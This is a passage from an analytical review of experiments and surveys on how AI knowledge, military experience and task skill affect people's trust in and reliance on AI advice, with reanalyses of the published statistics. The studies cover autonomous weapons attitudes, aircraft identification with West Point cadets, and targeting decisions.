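| Automated cyber defence | 0.061* | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.042 |

People with more AI experience were more supportive of using AI in cars and surgery, and probably in cyber defence. Horowitz and colleagues correctly report that scores on their AI knowledge quiz were not associated with greater support for any of the four technologies, but they do not discuss the significant association between higher scores and lower support for autonomous weapons. People who answered both quiz questions correctly were almost 0.3 points less supportive of these weapons than otherwise similar people who got neither right, a fairly large gap given that average support was only about 2.

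The full score's association with support for weapons is close to zero because its parts offset each other. Use of AI at home or work leaned towards more support, while knowledge went with less. If Biester's measure of AI knowledge mixed facts with experience, the same cancelling could have happened there.

The quiz was a weak measure, however. One of its two questions asked which of four techniques was not a form of supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. The answer is principal component analysis, which few members of the public are likely to have heard of. Each question had four options, so a person who guessed at both had a 44% chance of getting at least one right. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the questions were too hard. So much guessing would normally hide a relationship, which makes the result for weapons more striking, but it is one of many associations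 in the table and could be due to chance.

The question about weapons also measured something other than trust. It asked people how much they would support weapons that select targets and fire without human input, if technology advanced that far. Someone could expect such a weapon to work perfectly and oppose it for that reason. Trust in a system and support for its use can move in opposite directions, and a set of consumer studies suggests that AI knowledge can make them diverge.

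Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's AI knowledge with much longer quizzes of 17 or 25 questions, then measured their receptivity, meaning how inclined they were to use AI. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives asked at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who understand AI.

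People with lower quiz scores were generally more receptive to AI. Among 234 undergraduates, they were more willing to let a chatbot help write their assignments (a correlation of about −0.23, calculated, like the next two, from the study's test statistics). Among 401 online participants, they reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months (about −0.28). Among 1,006 Americans, they had a stronger preference for AI over a human across five tasks (about −0.32). A fourth study, with 1,000 people, found a correlation of only −0.07 between scores and general readiness to adopt AI products, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on what people are asked.

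Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that the public was less receptive to AI in countries with more AI expertise. This is much weaker evidence about individuals. The measure of expertise drew on data such as job titles and online courses, which describe a country's AI specialists better than its ordinary citizens. The association also shrank by about 40% when the researchers adjusted for how developed each country was.

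Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When a program writes a love poem, a person with little AI knowledge may feel awe, whereas someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. In the study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores did find AI more magical, and they were more willing to use it even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

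The Twente thesis used the Trust in Automation Scale, which measures whether people consider a system reliable and whether they consider it deceptive. These judgments are closer to beliefs about capability, which rose with AI knowledge in the consumer research, than to receptivity, which fell. If the consumer results carried over, people in Biester's study who knew more about AI should have scored higher on the scale, even if they were less eager to see the system in use.

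Whether these findings carry over to military AI depends partly on the task. In their last study, Tully and colleagues gave some people tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, and gave others tasks that don't. People with lower AI knowledge scores were more receptive to AI for the human-seeming tasks, while those with higher scores were more receptive for the other tasks. Searching satellite images for supply routes is mostly computation, so people who know more about AI might be more receptive to using it there. Deciding whether to kill someone seems to need human judgement, so people who know less about AI might be more willing to let it decide. The American survey gives some evidence that AI knowledge lowers support for autonomous weapons in particular, but nobody has yet tested the whole pattern with military tasks.

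Results tend to differ when studies let people rate their own AI knowledge. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 205 nursing students at Yeditepe University in Turkey. Students with higher AI literacy had more favourable attitudes to AI, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.52. *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES)* explains that the questionnaire used to measure literacy asks people how far they agree that, for example, they can choose the most suitable AI for a particular task. It contains no factual questions, and people who enjoy using AI will probably agree with such statements whether or not they could pass a test of AI knowledge.

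The nursing students differ from American consumers in many ways, so the type of measure may not be the only reason for the contrast in their results. The lack of a positive correlation in the Twente study is about what one would expect from the American surveys if Biester gave participants a factual quiz. It is more surprising if participants rated their own knowledge, because people who feel knowledgeable about AI generally like it.

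### Military service and other domain experience

There is less evidence on domain knowledge, and most of it comes from indirect measures. Horowitz and colleagues recorded whether people had served in the armed forces, and found that service was not associated with greater support for autonomous weapons or automated cyber defence. Veterans should know more about the military than other people and probably think better of it too, so this counts somewhat against the Twente result. However, each survey included only about 110 veterans (11% of the sample), too few to rule out a modest effect. The comparison also controlled for political party, which may have removed some of the influence of pro-military attitudes, because Republicans were more supportive of autonomous weapons than Democrats.

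For cars, people who do a task can be roughly compared with people who don't in the same survey. The 123 respondents without a driving licence averaged 2.52 for support of self-driving vehicles, against 2.37 for those with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More than 60% of people who had used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42% of those who had never used the apps. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that handing a task to another person makes it easier to hand it to a machine. Commanders already delegate most of what AI might do for them, while analysts and gunners do the work themselves, so two people with equal knowledge of war might differ in how willing they are to let a machine take over. However, young people who live in cities and like new technology are also more likely to use ride-hailing apps, and the survey could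 account for only some of these differences.

In *Trust in Prediction Models*, four participants who knew both agriculture and prediction methods looked at food price forecasts without knowing what model had produced them, and explained aloud why they trusted them or not. Two of them drew opposite conclusions from their knowledge of the same markets. The economist expected prices to rise more gently than the forecast showed and reported low trust, while the agricultural researcher thought that prices usually go up and reported high trust. Participants also often noticed that the model had missed a jump in prices in 2007, but they knew enough history to excuse the error by suggesting that the financial crisis might have caused the jump.

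Knowledge of prediction methods also affected their trust in different ways. A quality manager refused to trust any model without knowing how its makers had built it and what data they had used. The agricultural researcher correctly guessed that the model was a regression, a curve fitted to past data, and remained confident in it. The investigators had extended a very simple curve five years into the future purely for illustration, so the manager's doubts were better founded than the researcher's confidence. Four people are too few to show how common these reactions are, but their responses show how expertise could strongly affect each person's trust and still have almost no correlation with trust across a group.

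Pak and colleagues show that being in the military can affect trust for reasons other than knowledge. They surveyed their cadets and civilian students, along with 36 older adults (average age about 70), using 16 short scenarios about consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. In one, a pacemaker adjusts itself correctly to its owner's activity. In another, a rancher's weather radio sounds an alarm for a storm more than 500 miles away. People's trust in the automation depended on a combination of their group, the field, the device's reliability, and whether the device only informed its user or made the decision itself.

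A 19-year-old cadet has no reason to know more about pacemakers or weather radios than a student of the same age, so differences between the two groups must come from something else, such as military discipline or the kind of person who applies to West Point. These factors would also affect a survey about military AI. The results also suggest that a person's trust in one kind of automation is a poor predictor of their trust in another.

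Recent surveys of serving officers have addressed other questions. Lushenko varied features of the AI, such as its precision and purpose, to find out which raised American officers' trust. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 about how acceptable they found the use of AI. A survey that tested military personnel on both warfare and AI, and then measured their trust in one particular system, would bear much more directly on Biester's claim, but nobody seems to have published one. It would have to include many ranks and trades. Staff officers all know a great deal about war and probably differ far more in what they know about AI, so a survey of them alone could make AI knowledge look like the better predictor only because their knowledge of war varies so little.

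## Aircraft identification experiments with the public and with cadets

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task in which they could accept or reject a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. This comparison shows whether future army officers behave differently from civilians. Both studies measured participants' AI background, attitudes to AI and skill at the task, but neither tested their knowledge of warfare.

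### The task and the advice

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They worked through these steps:

1. In five practice rounds, they classified aircraft from clear pictures with no time limit, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.
2. In ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft that was partly hidden. The first five rounds were easier and left enough visible to work out the answer. In the harder five, one of the identifying features could be hidden completely.
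3. After each first answer, a "team member" usually recommended "friendly" or "enemy". This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
4. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still going through both.
5. Participants saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it.

In about one round in nine, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

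The researchers randomly assigned the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right. The advice was correct in four of the nine possible conditions and wrong in four, so every adviser was right only about half the time. An algorithm described as "extensively tested" made as many mistakes as one described as still in training. Participants did not know this and had little chance to find out, because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

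This design makes switching rates easier to interpret than they would be with an accurate adviser. The advice contradicted everyone's first answer about half the time, regardless of skill, so a low switching rate does reflect reluctance to change an answer. However, the experiment cannot show whether people adjust to an adviser's real accuracy, because no adviser was better than a coin toss. Anyone who could identify the aircraft even slightly better than chance would have done best to ignore all of the advisers.

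### AI background and switching among the public

Participants in the nine-country survey changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance rises and then falls as AI background increases. They tested this with a regression that controlled for age, sex, education, political views, country, practice score and attitudes to AI, among other things. The table shows the predicted chance of switching after advice from an AI.

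| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| AI knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| AI experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| AI background (all three) | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures rise and then fall, which Horowitz and Kahn treat as strong support for their theory in their 2024 published version. The rise is convincing and is steepest for familiarity, so just having heard or read about AI seems to make people more willing to take its advice.

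The fall is less certain. The regression used a curve with a single bend, in which AI background (B, from 0 to 1) changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289B − 1.547B²

This expression is largest when B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The 16% figure applies to a score of 1, which nobody achieved. The highest score was about 0.9, where the curve gives a switching rate of about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. A curve of this kind also has to come down as steeply as it goes up, even if there are few data at the upper end.

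The raw averages also fall, so the fall isn't purely a product of the equation. They peak much earlier, at a score of about 0.2, then decline and level off. It seems safe to conclude that people with a little AI background switch more than people with none. Those with a lot probably switch somewhat less than those with a little, but it is hard to tell how much less from so few people.

Half of the advice was correct and some people switched to the right answer, so a peak in switching is also not necessarily a peak in automation bias. For people whose practice scores were below 60%, Horowitz and Kahn counted the switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong on an algorithm's advice, and calculated what share were improvements. The share was about 50% among people with little AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. Someone who was guessing and switched blindly would improve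 about half the time, so people with more AI background must have been accepting good advice more readily than bad. This is the best evidence from either experiment that AI background improves calibration, although few people had both a low practice score and a high AI background.

### Attitudes and skill among the public

Horowitz and Kahn measured trust with the seven statements about AI in general. People with the lowest scores switched least after advice from an algorithm, and it made little difference to them whether the algorithm was well tested. People with above-average trust switched noticeably more after advice from a well-tested algorithm than after advice from one still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people consider evidence about a particular system only once they are willing to trust the technology at all.

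They also conclude that people with more positive attitudes to AI rely on it more, but their regression does not clearly support this. After controlling for AI background, attitudes have a small negative association with switching, which is not quite significant at the 5% level. If higher scores mean more favourable attitudes, people who liked AI were no more likely to follow it than people with similar AI backgrounds who didn't.

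Practice scores were more clearly related to reliance. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after more than 25% of an algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to the description, switching about 20% of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for one still in training. When the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people switched in about 24% of rounds regardless of their practice score.

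Horowitz and Kahn interpret practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, because participants knew how well they had done. The scores also reflect task skill, which the experiment cannot separate from confidence, and they are a poor measure of both. With two possible answers, guessing gives an average of 2.5 correct out of 5, and the public averaged 2.65. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation would have been 1.12, and it was actually 1.21, so about four-fifths of the variation was luck. Since such a noisy score still predicted switching, the real relationship between skill and reliance is probably stronger than a drop from 25% to 18% suggests.

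The low average also makes it harder to describe following wrong advice as automation bias. The pictures in the easier rounds contained enough information to work out the answer, but many participants evidently couldn't use it or didn't try. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively.

### West Point cadets and matched civilians

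Kahn and colleagues recruited their cadets from an international relations course that all West Point students must take. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The comparison group was the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Matched civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
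| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| AI knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| Women | 57% | 28% |

The difference in trust is tiny. Kahn and colleagues report it as highly significant, but their test counts each person ten times, once for each aircraft. Counting each person once would reduce the test statistic from 5.5 to about 1.7, too low to be significant. The much larger differences in AI background and knowledge would easily remain significant after the same correction.

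Civilians and cadets differed more on individual statements than in their total scores. Among civilians, those who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. But cadets were far less likely than civilians to find AI sinister. Their warmer feelings about AI and lower opinion of its accuracy nearly cancelled out in the total score. Of the seven statements, the one about accuracy comes closest to measuring trust as an expectation of good performance, and by that measure cadets trusted AI less.

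The cadets' scores neither confirm nor contradict the Twente result, because the statements were about AI in general and cadets might think differently about the army's own tools.

The cadets also changed their answers less often than the civilians. The switching rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in the summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but in both sets of figures cadets switched around 60% as often as civilians.

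### Wrong advice followed

Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias using only the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Their regression predicts rates about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The two sets of figures are consistent but use different denominators. The lower percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The regression uses only rounds with wrong advice. The table shows the conversion, assuming exactly half of the advice was wrong.

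| | Matched civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Wrong advice followed | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimated) | 796 | 258 |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
| Rate predicted by the regression | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The higher figures better measure how easily an AI misled people. Civilians followed nearly one in five of its wrong recommendations, and cadets followed about one in twelve. The cadet figure is imprecise because it depends on only 20 errors, and the regression's 95% confidence interval for it is 4.4% to 12.1%. The interval for civilians is 15.0% to 21.3%, so the difference between the groups is still clear.

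### Correct advice rejected

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that the groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, and that whatever helped cadets reject wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

These figures cannot measure aversion alone. If half of the advice was right, cadets got correct advice in about 258 rounds and "rejected" it in 229 of them, or 89%. A person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer, so cadets would have had to get at least 89% of their first answers wrong in those rounds, after getting 77% of their practice answers right. The count must include rounds in which the first answer was already correct, the AI agreed and the participant kept it.

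Other researchers do not count such rounds as rejections. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, describes three ways to classify decisions made with AI advice. When a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all correct, two of them count this as good reliance and the third leaves it out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that such cases are left out because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched what they already thought.

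A proper comparison would use only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. This requires knowing how often first answers were right in the test rounds. The next table estimates the results under two assumptions about each group, the first being that people did as well in the test as in practice. The estimates also assume that people switched answers only when the AI disagreed with them.

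| Assumed accuracy of first answers | Wrong advice followed when it contradicted the first answer | Correct advice followed when it contradicted the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians, 52% | 35% | 20% |
| Civilians, 65% | 28% | 28% |
| Cadets, 77% | 10% | 49% |
| Cadets, 60% | 13% | 28% |

For civilians, 65% may be the more accurate figure. At 52%, they would have followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice, which is hard to explain. They may also have improved with practice. For cadets, the time limit and the hidden features could have lowered accuracy below the 77% they achieved in practice.

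Civilians rejected between 72% and 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them. Cadets rejected about half of such advice if they were right 77% of the time, but 72% if they were right only 60% of the time. Cadets may therefore have been less averse to good advice than civilians, as Kahn and colleagues originally predicted, or about equally averse.

On either assumption, the cadets followed correct advice at least twice as readily as wrong advice, while the civilians showed no such preference. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias therefore seems to reflect more than a general reluctance to change their minds. These estimates are rough, because they imply that cadets followed correct advice about 29 times, and that number could easily be ten higher or lower if the advice did not split exactly in half.

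### The adviser's testing

Cadets also responded more than the matched civilians to what they read about the adviser's testing. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to cadets (6.5% and 6.1%), and civilians switched slightly more for an AI than for a human (12.1% and 11.1%).

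Good testing raised switching by 3.9 percentage points among cadets and 0.3 points among civilians. As with the two correlations in the Twente thesis, the contrast in significance proves little by itself, but here the difference between the groups is fairly well supported. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred, or slightly more often after allowing for the same people making several decisions. Civilians in general do respond to such information. Across the whole nine-country sample, a description of good testing produced a significant 1.7-point increase in switching after AI advice.

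Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the description was uninformative, and cadets who believed the description took more advice from an adviser that was no better. Officers can reasonably give more weight to a system that has passed more tests, and they will often have little else to go on. But this leads to calibrated trust only if the test results are reported honestly, and a seller may exaggerate them.

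Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described this result as cadets checking the tool's own confidence indicators, and the automation bias result as people trusting "a mistaken chatbot". Participants read one sentence about the adviser's testing and training, and saw no chatbot or confidence score. That sentence was the same for all ten aircraft, except for the random choice between its two versions. An indicator that changed with the difficulty of each picture would have better tested whether cadets can tell when to rely on a system.

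### The regression

Kahn and colleagues then tested whether the difference in automation bias remained after controlling for the other variables they had measured. Their regression covered 870 of the easier rounds in which an AI gave wrong advice, and predicted whether the participant followed that advice.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Being a cadet | −0.937 | 0.371 |
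| AI background | 0.069 | 0.116 |
| Attitudes to AI | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| Practice score | −0.067 | 0.120 |
| Age | 0.120 | 0.107 |
| Being female | 0.071 | 0.201 |

Being a cadet was the only significant predictor of following wrong advice. Cadets had about 61% lower odds of doing so (95% confidence interval 19% to 81%). At face value, membership of the academy matters, while AI background, attitudes to AI and skill at the task do not. However, the results for AI background and practice score need a closer look.

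The regression has only a linear term for AI background, so it could miss a hump. A squared term might not have helped much, because Horowitz and Kahn detected their hump with more than 26,000 observations, thirty times as many as this regression has.

Even so, the hump does not explain why cadets did better. Under the original weights, the cadets' average AI background would be about 0.39, and the civilians' 0.25. For these scores, the equation from the first study predicts switching rates of about 25% for cadets and 24% for civilians, so cadets are close to the peak and should have switched slightly more. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are further along the curve towards calibration. The raw averages fit this argument better than the equation does, because they peak at about 0.2. Both versions of the curve predict a much smaller difference in switching than the one observed between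 the groups.

The straight-line estimate also suggests that AI background explains little of the difference between cadets and civilians. The sizes of the standard errors suggest that the index coefficients are effects per standard deviation, and cadets scored roughly one standard deviation higher than civilians. If so, the lower end of the confidence interval implies that the cadets' extra AI background reduced their odds of following wrong advice by about 15%, far less than 61%. However, a poor measure can hide a stronger effect, and a third of this index came from a two-question quiz.

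### Skill at the task or membership of the profession

The practice score is even weaker evidence for ruling out skill. Luck accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in scores among the matched civilians and about 60% among cadets. Controlling for such a score removes only a small part of the real difference in skill. The rest remains in the coefficient for being a cadet, because being a cadet is itself good evidence of skill at the task. The regression therefore cannot show that cadets resisted wrong advice for reasons other than being better at recognising aircraft. With forty practice rounds instead of five, real skill would have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation among civilians, and the comparison would have been much more informative.

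Skill also affects this measure of automation bias in two opposite ways. It can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also gives them more chances to be misled, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right. Suppose a novice's first answer is right in 50 of 100 rounds with wrong advice, and the novice switches in 30% of those, making 15 errors. A skilled participant who is right in 90 of the rounds and switches in 15% of those makes about 14 errors, nearly as many despite being half as likely to switch. This could explain why practice scores predicted switching in the first study but did not predict automation bias in the second.

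The cadets' higher practice scores are surprising, since Horowitz and Kahn chose the task partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to be better at it than civilians. Cadets may have seen more aircraft, but they may also have read the instructions more carefully. An email from their course director about a task that resembles their future job probably encouraged more effort than an online survey did. Such motivation would raise practice scores and make people check the picture again before accepting advice, even if military knowledge contributed nothing.

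The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the army. The civilians came from nine countries, including Russia and China, and the regression did not control for country. Comparing the cadets only with American students would have been a closer match, although the 2022 survey probably included fewer than a hundred within the age and education limits. More than half of the cadets who received the email did not take part, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

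The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them or shortly before the first was complete. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has not changed much. The first point is sound for practice scores, but the experiments are about whether people believe an algorithm, and by 2025 many students had seen chatbots give confident wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must come from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. The same exposure could have made civilians of the same age more sceptical by 2025. Giving the task to civilian students that year would have shown whether it did.

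Kahn and colleagues favour West Point's training in AI and in wartime decisions as the explanation, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the people who apply and get in may have been harder to mislead from the start. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Comparing first-year and final-year cadets would help to separate the effects of selection and training, because both groups passed the same selection but only the final-year cadets have had most of the teaching.

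Task skill has more direct support than the other explanations. It predicted less switching among thousands of members of the public in a single survey, and cadets had much more of it. Academy membership had a stronger association with resisting wrong advice, but it combines skill, AI background, motivation, nationality, selection and training, and the 2025 survey measured only some of these. Knowledge of warfare may also set cadets apart, but to find out, the researchers would have had to test cadets on it and see whether those who knew more were harder to mislead.

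## Experiments with serving personnel and security professionals

The West Point cadets had not yet served as officers. Other researchers have recruited people whose jobs make them more likely to have domain knowledge, including American national security staff, Israeli military personnel, senior US officers and fighter pilots. These researchers mostly inferred that knowledge from participants' jobs rather than testing it, so their results show how professionals treat advice from machines more clearly than they show why.

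### Forecasts by national security professionals

One experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph, then gave the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. After each answer, participants saw an estimate that they were told came from either an algorithm or other people, and they could revise their own. The number was the same in both cases.

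Logg and colleagues measured reliance as the "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, reads an estimate of 163 and settles on 149 has moved 6 of a possible 20 pounds, giving the advice a weight of 30%. This measure picks up small changes of mind that a switching rate would miss. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen stranger, people who want to be accurate should usually give it a weight of about 50%, but they typically give it only 30% to 35%.

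The public gave more weight to the algorithm than to other people. The professionals gave less than 30% weight to either, so they discounted advice from people as well as from the algorithm. They may have had good reason to trust their own judgment on sanctions or Brexit, but they had no obvious advantage in guessing a stranger's weight or Tesla's deliveries. Logg and colleagues included those two tasks because neither group should have felt expert at them. But their main analysis averages over all four tasks, so it doesn't show whether the professionals discounted advice more in their own field.

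The professionals were counted as experts because of their jobs. A government employee had sent the survey to email lists on national security, and most respondents worked for the government or its contractors. The only direct evidence of relevant experience is how often participants said they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). The professionals averaged 3.7 and the public 2.3, so many of these experts can't have been forecasting very often. The professionals were also older than the public sample, and 67 of the 70 were men.

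The same analysis included a crude self-rating of AI knowledge, in which people rated how certain they were that they knew what an algorithm is. Those who felt more certain gave less weight to both kinds of advice. Converting the published test statistics gives a correlation with weight on advice of about −0.16 for this self-rating and −0.30 for being a security professional. Domain expertise therefore appears to be the stronger influence, but the comparison is uneven because expertise was defined by profession and AI knowledge by a single question about one word. Both were associated with less reliance on advice, but the experiment did not measure trust as an attitude.

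### What ignoring the advice cost

Logg and colleagues report that the professionals' reluctance to take advice made them less accurate. The two groups' forecasts were about equally good when the advice was labelled as coming from a person, but the public's forecasts were better when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, apparently because the public had moved further towards the advice.

They scored each forecast by its squared error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), where an answer of 50% always gets 0.5.

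| Event | Advice | Outcome | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 cars | 20% | No, by 3,770 cars | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes, two days before the deadline | 1.55 |
| Britain begins to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average (lower is better), so a person who ignored it and answered 50% every time would have done better. The cyber question caused this poor average. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55, and ignoring the advice would probably have hurt the professionals' scores more than it did.

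Three events are too few to establish who forecasts well. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which assesses overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, illustrates the problem with a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck, and only a large number of such forecasts can separate the two. The finding that professionals discounted advice is solid, but this experiment adds only a little support for the claim that doing so made them less accurate. That claim is plausible mainly because the average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's.

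Another experiment by Logg and colleagues helps to explain the discounting. They asked 403 members of the public whether to base a bonus payment on an algorithm's estimate or a human's. Of those offered another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those who could use their own. The two groups were almost equally confident in the algorithm, so people's regard for their own judgement had lowered reliance by 22 percentage points without lowering trust. A career in national security may have a similar effect.

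### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers found a similar indifference to AI in a task much closer to combat. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 officer cadets to operate a simulated remote gun that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They each watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers. They could fire by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first.

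The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object, which was a camera in one scene and a phone in the other. Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated image-recognition software. Of the 24 clips, a third had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none.

The cadets already had some military training. Dobos and colleagues excluded first-year students, most participants were in their third year, and all were used to shooting scenarios from their training. Nearly half had taken a university course in military ethics. But the researchers did not test the cadets' knowledge or have civilians do the task for comparison.

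Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied on their own eyes. They suggest that people feel more comfortable with their senses than with an unfamiliar tool, even one they believe to be accurate. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have persuaded some to ignore them.

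Relying on their own eyes did not always help the cadets. Dobos and colleagues publish the coefficients of their statistical models. If these are ordinary logistic models, the coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions.

| Scene and footage | Stranger with a weapon | Stranger with a camera or phone |
|---|---|---|
| First scene, higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| First scene, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
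| Second scene, higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
| Second scene, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

In the first scene, the cadets apparently shot the person with the camera most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Dobos and colleagues' description of the right decision in their scenarios as fairly obvious. A correct label would have been very useful there, but the cadets seem to have gained nothing from it. In the second scene they were nearly always right without help, so labels could make little difference.

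Even so, the lack of a significant effect does not show that there was no effect. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four models. If cadets in the first scene, which had sharper footage, decided correctly in 70% of clips with incorrect labels, the published estimates are compatible with anything from about 57% to 85% for clips with correct labels. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 15 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to the person holding the camera.

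The labels, like the advice in the aircraft experiments, were wrong half the time, so the results can't show whether the same cadets would have ignored labels that were right 95% of the time.

### Human analysts and AI as sources of targets

The largest experiment with military personnel involved decisions that people had less chance to check for themselves. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they did not predict whether participants would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because AI has limitations and it is unclear who is responsible for its mistakes.

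Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was larger for strikes expected to cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

This need not mean that participants trusted the AI less when more lives were at risk. Suppose an officer thinks a target identified by a human analyst is 90% likely to be genuine and one identified by an AI is 80% likely to be. If few civilians are nearby, the officer might approve any strike with at least a 70% chance of hitting a genuine target, and so approve both. If many are nearby, the officer might require 85% and approve only the strike on the analyst's target. The officer's trust in each source is the same in both cases,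 but the difference in trust between the sources affects the decision only when many civilians are nearby.

Shandler and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion and report no evidence of automation bias. Both terms describe errors, though, and approval rates alone cannot show whether an approval was a mistake. If participants approved 80% of strikes proposed by humans and 70% of those proposed by AI, but only half of each deserved approval, they would be averse to AI relative to humans and still approve far too many of the strikes it proposed. If they had learned from experience that human analysts make fewer errors, preferring the humans would not be a bias.

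The finding counts against the claim that soldiers are more easily persuaded by a recommendation because a computer made it. Shereshevsky writes that this claim is becoming conventional wisdom because legal and ethical scholars have repeated it so often, mostly without evidence from military decisions. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study. People who know researchers are watching may take more care than they would under pressure in wartime.

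### The effect of showing source data

The gap between human and AI disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), this was due to "explainable AI" features, and participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, describes these features as three points of source data shown with each strike scenario.

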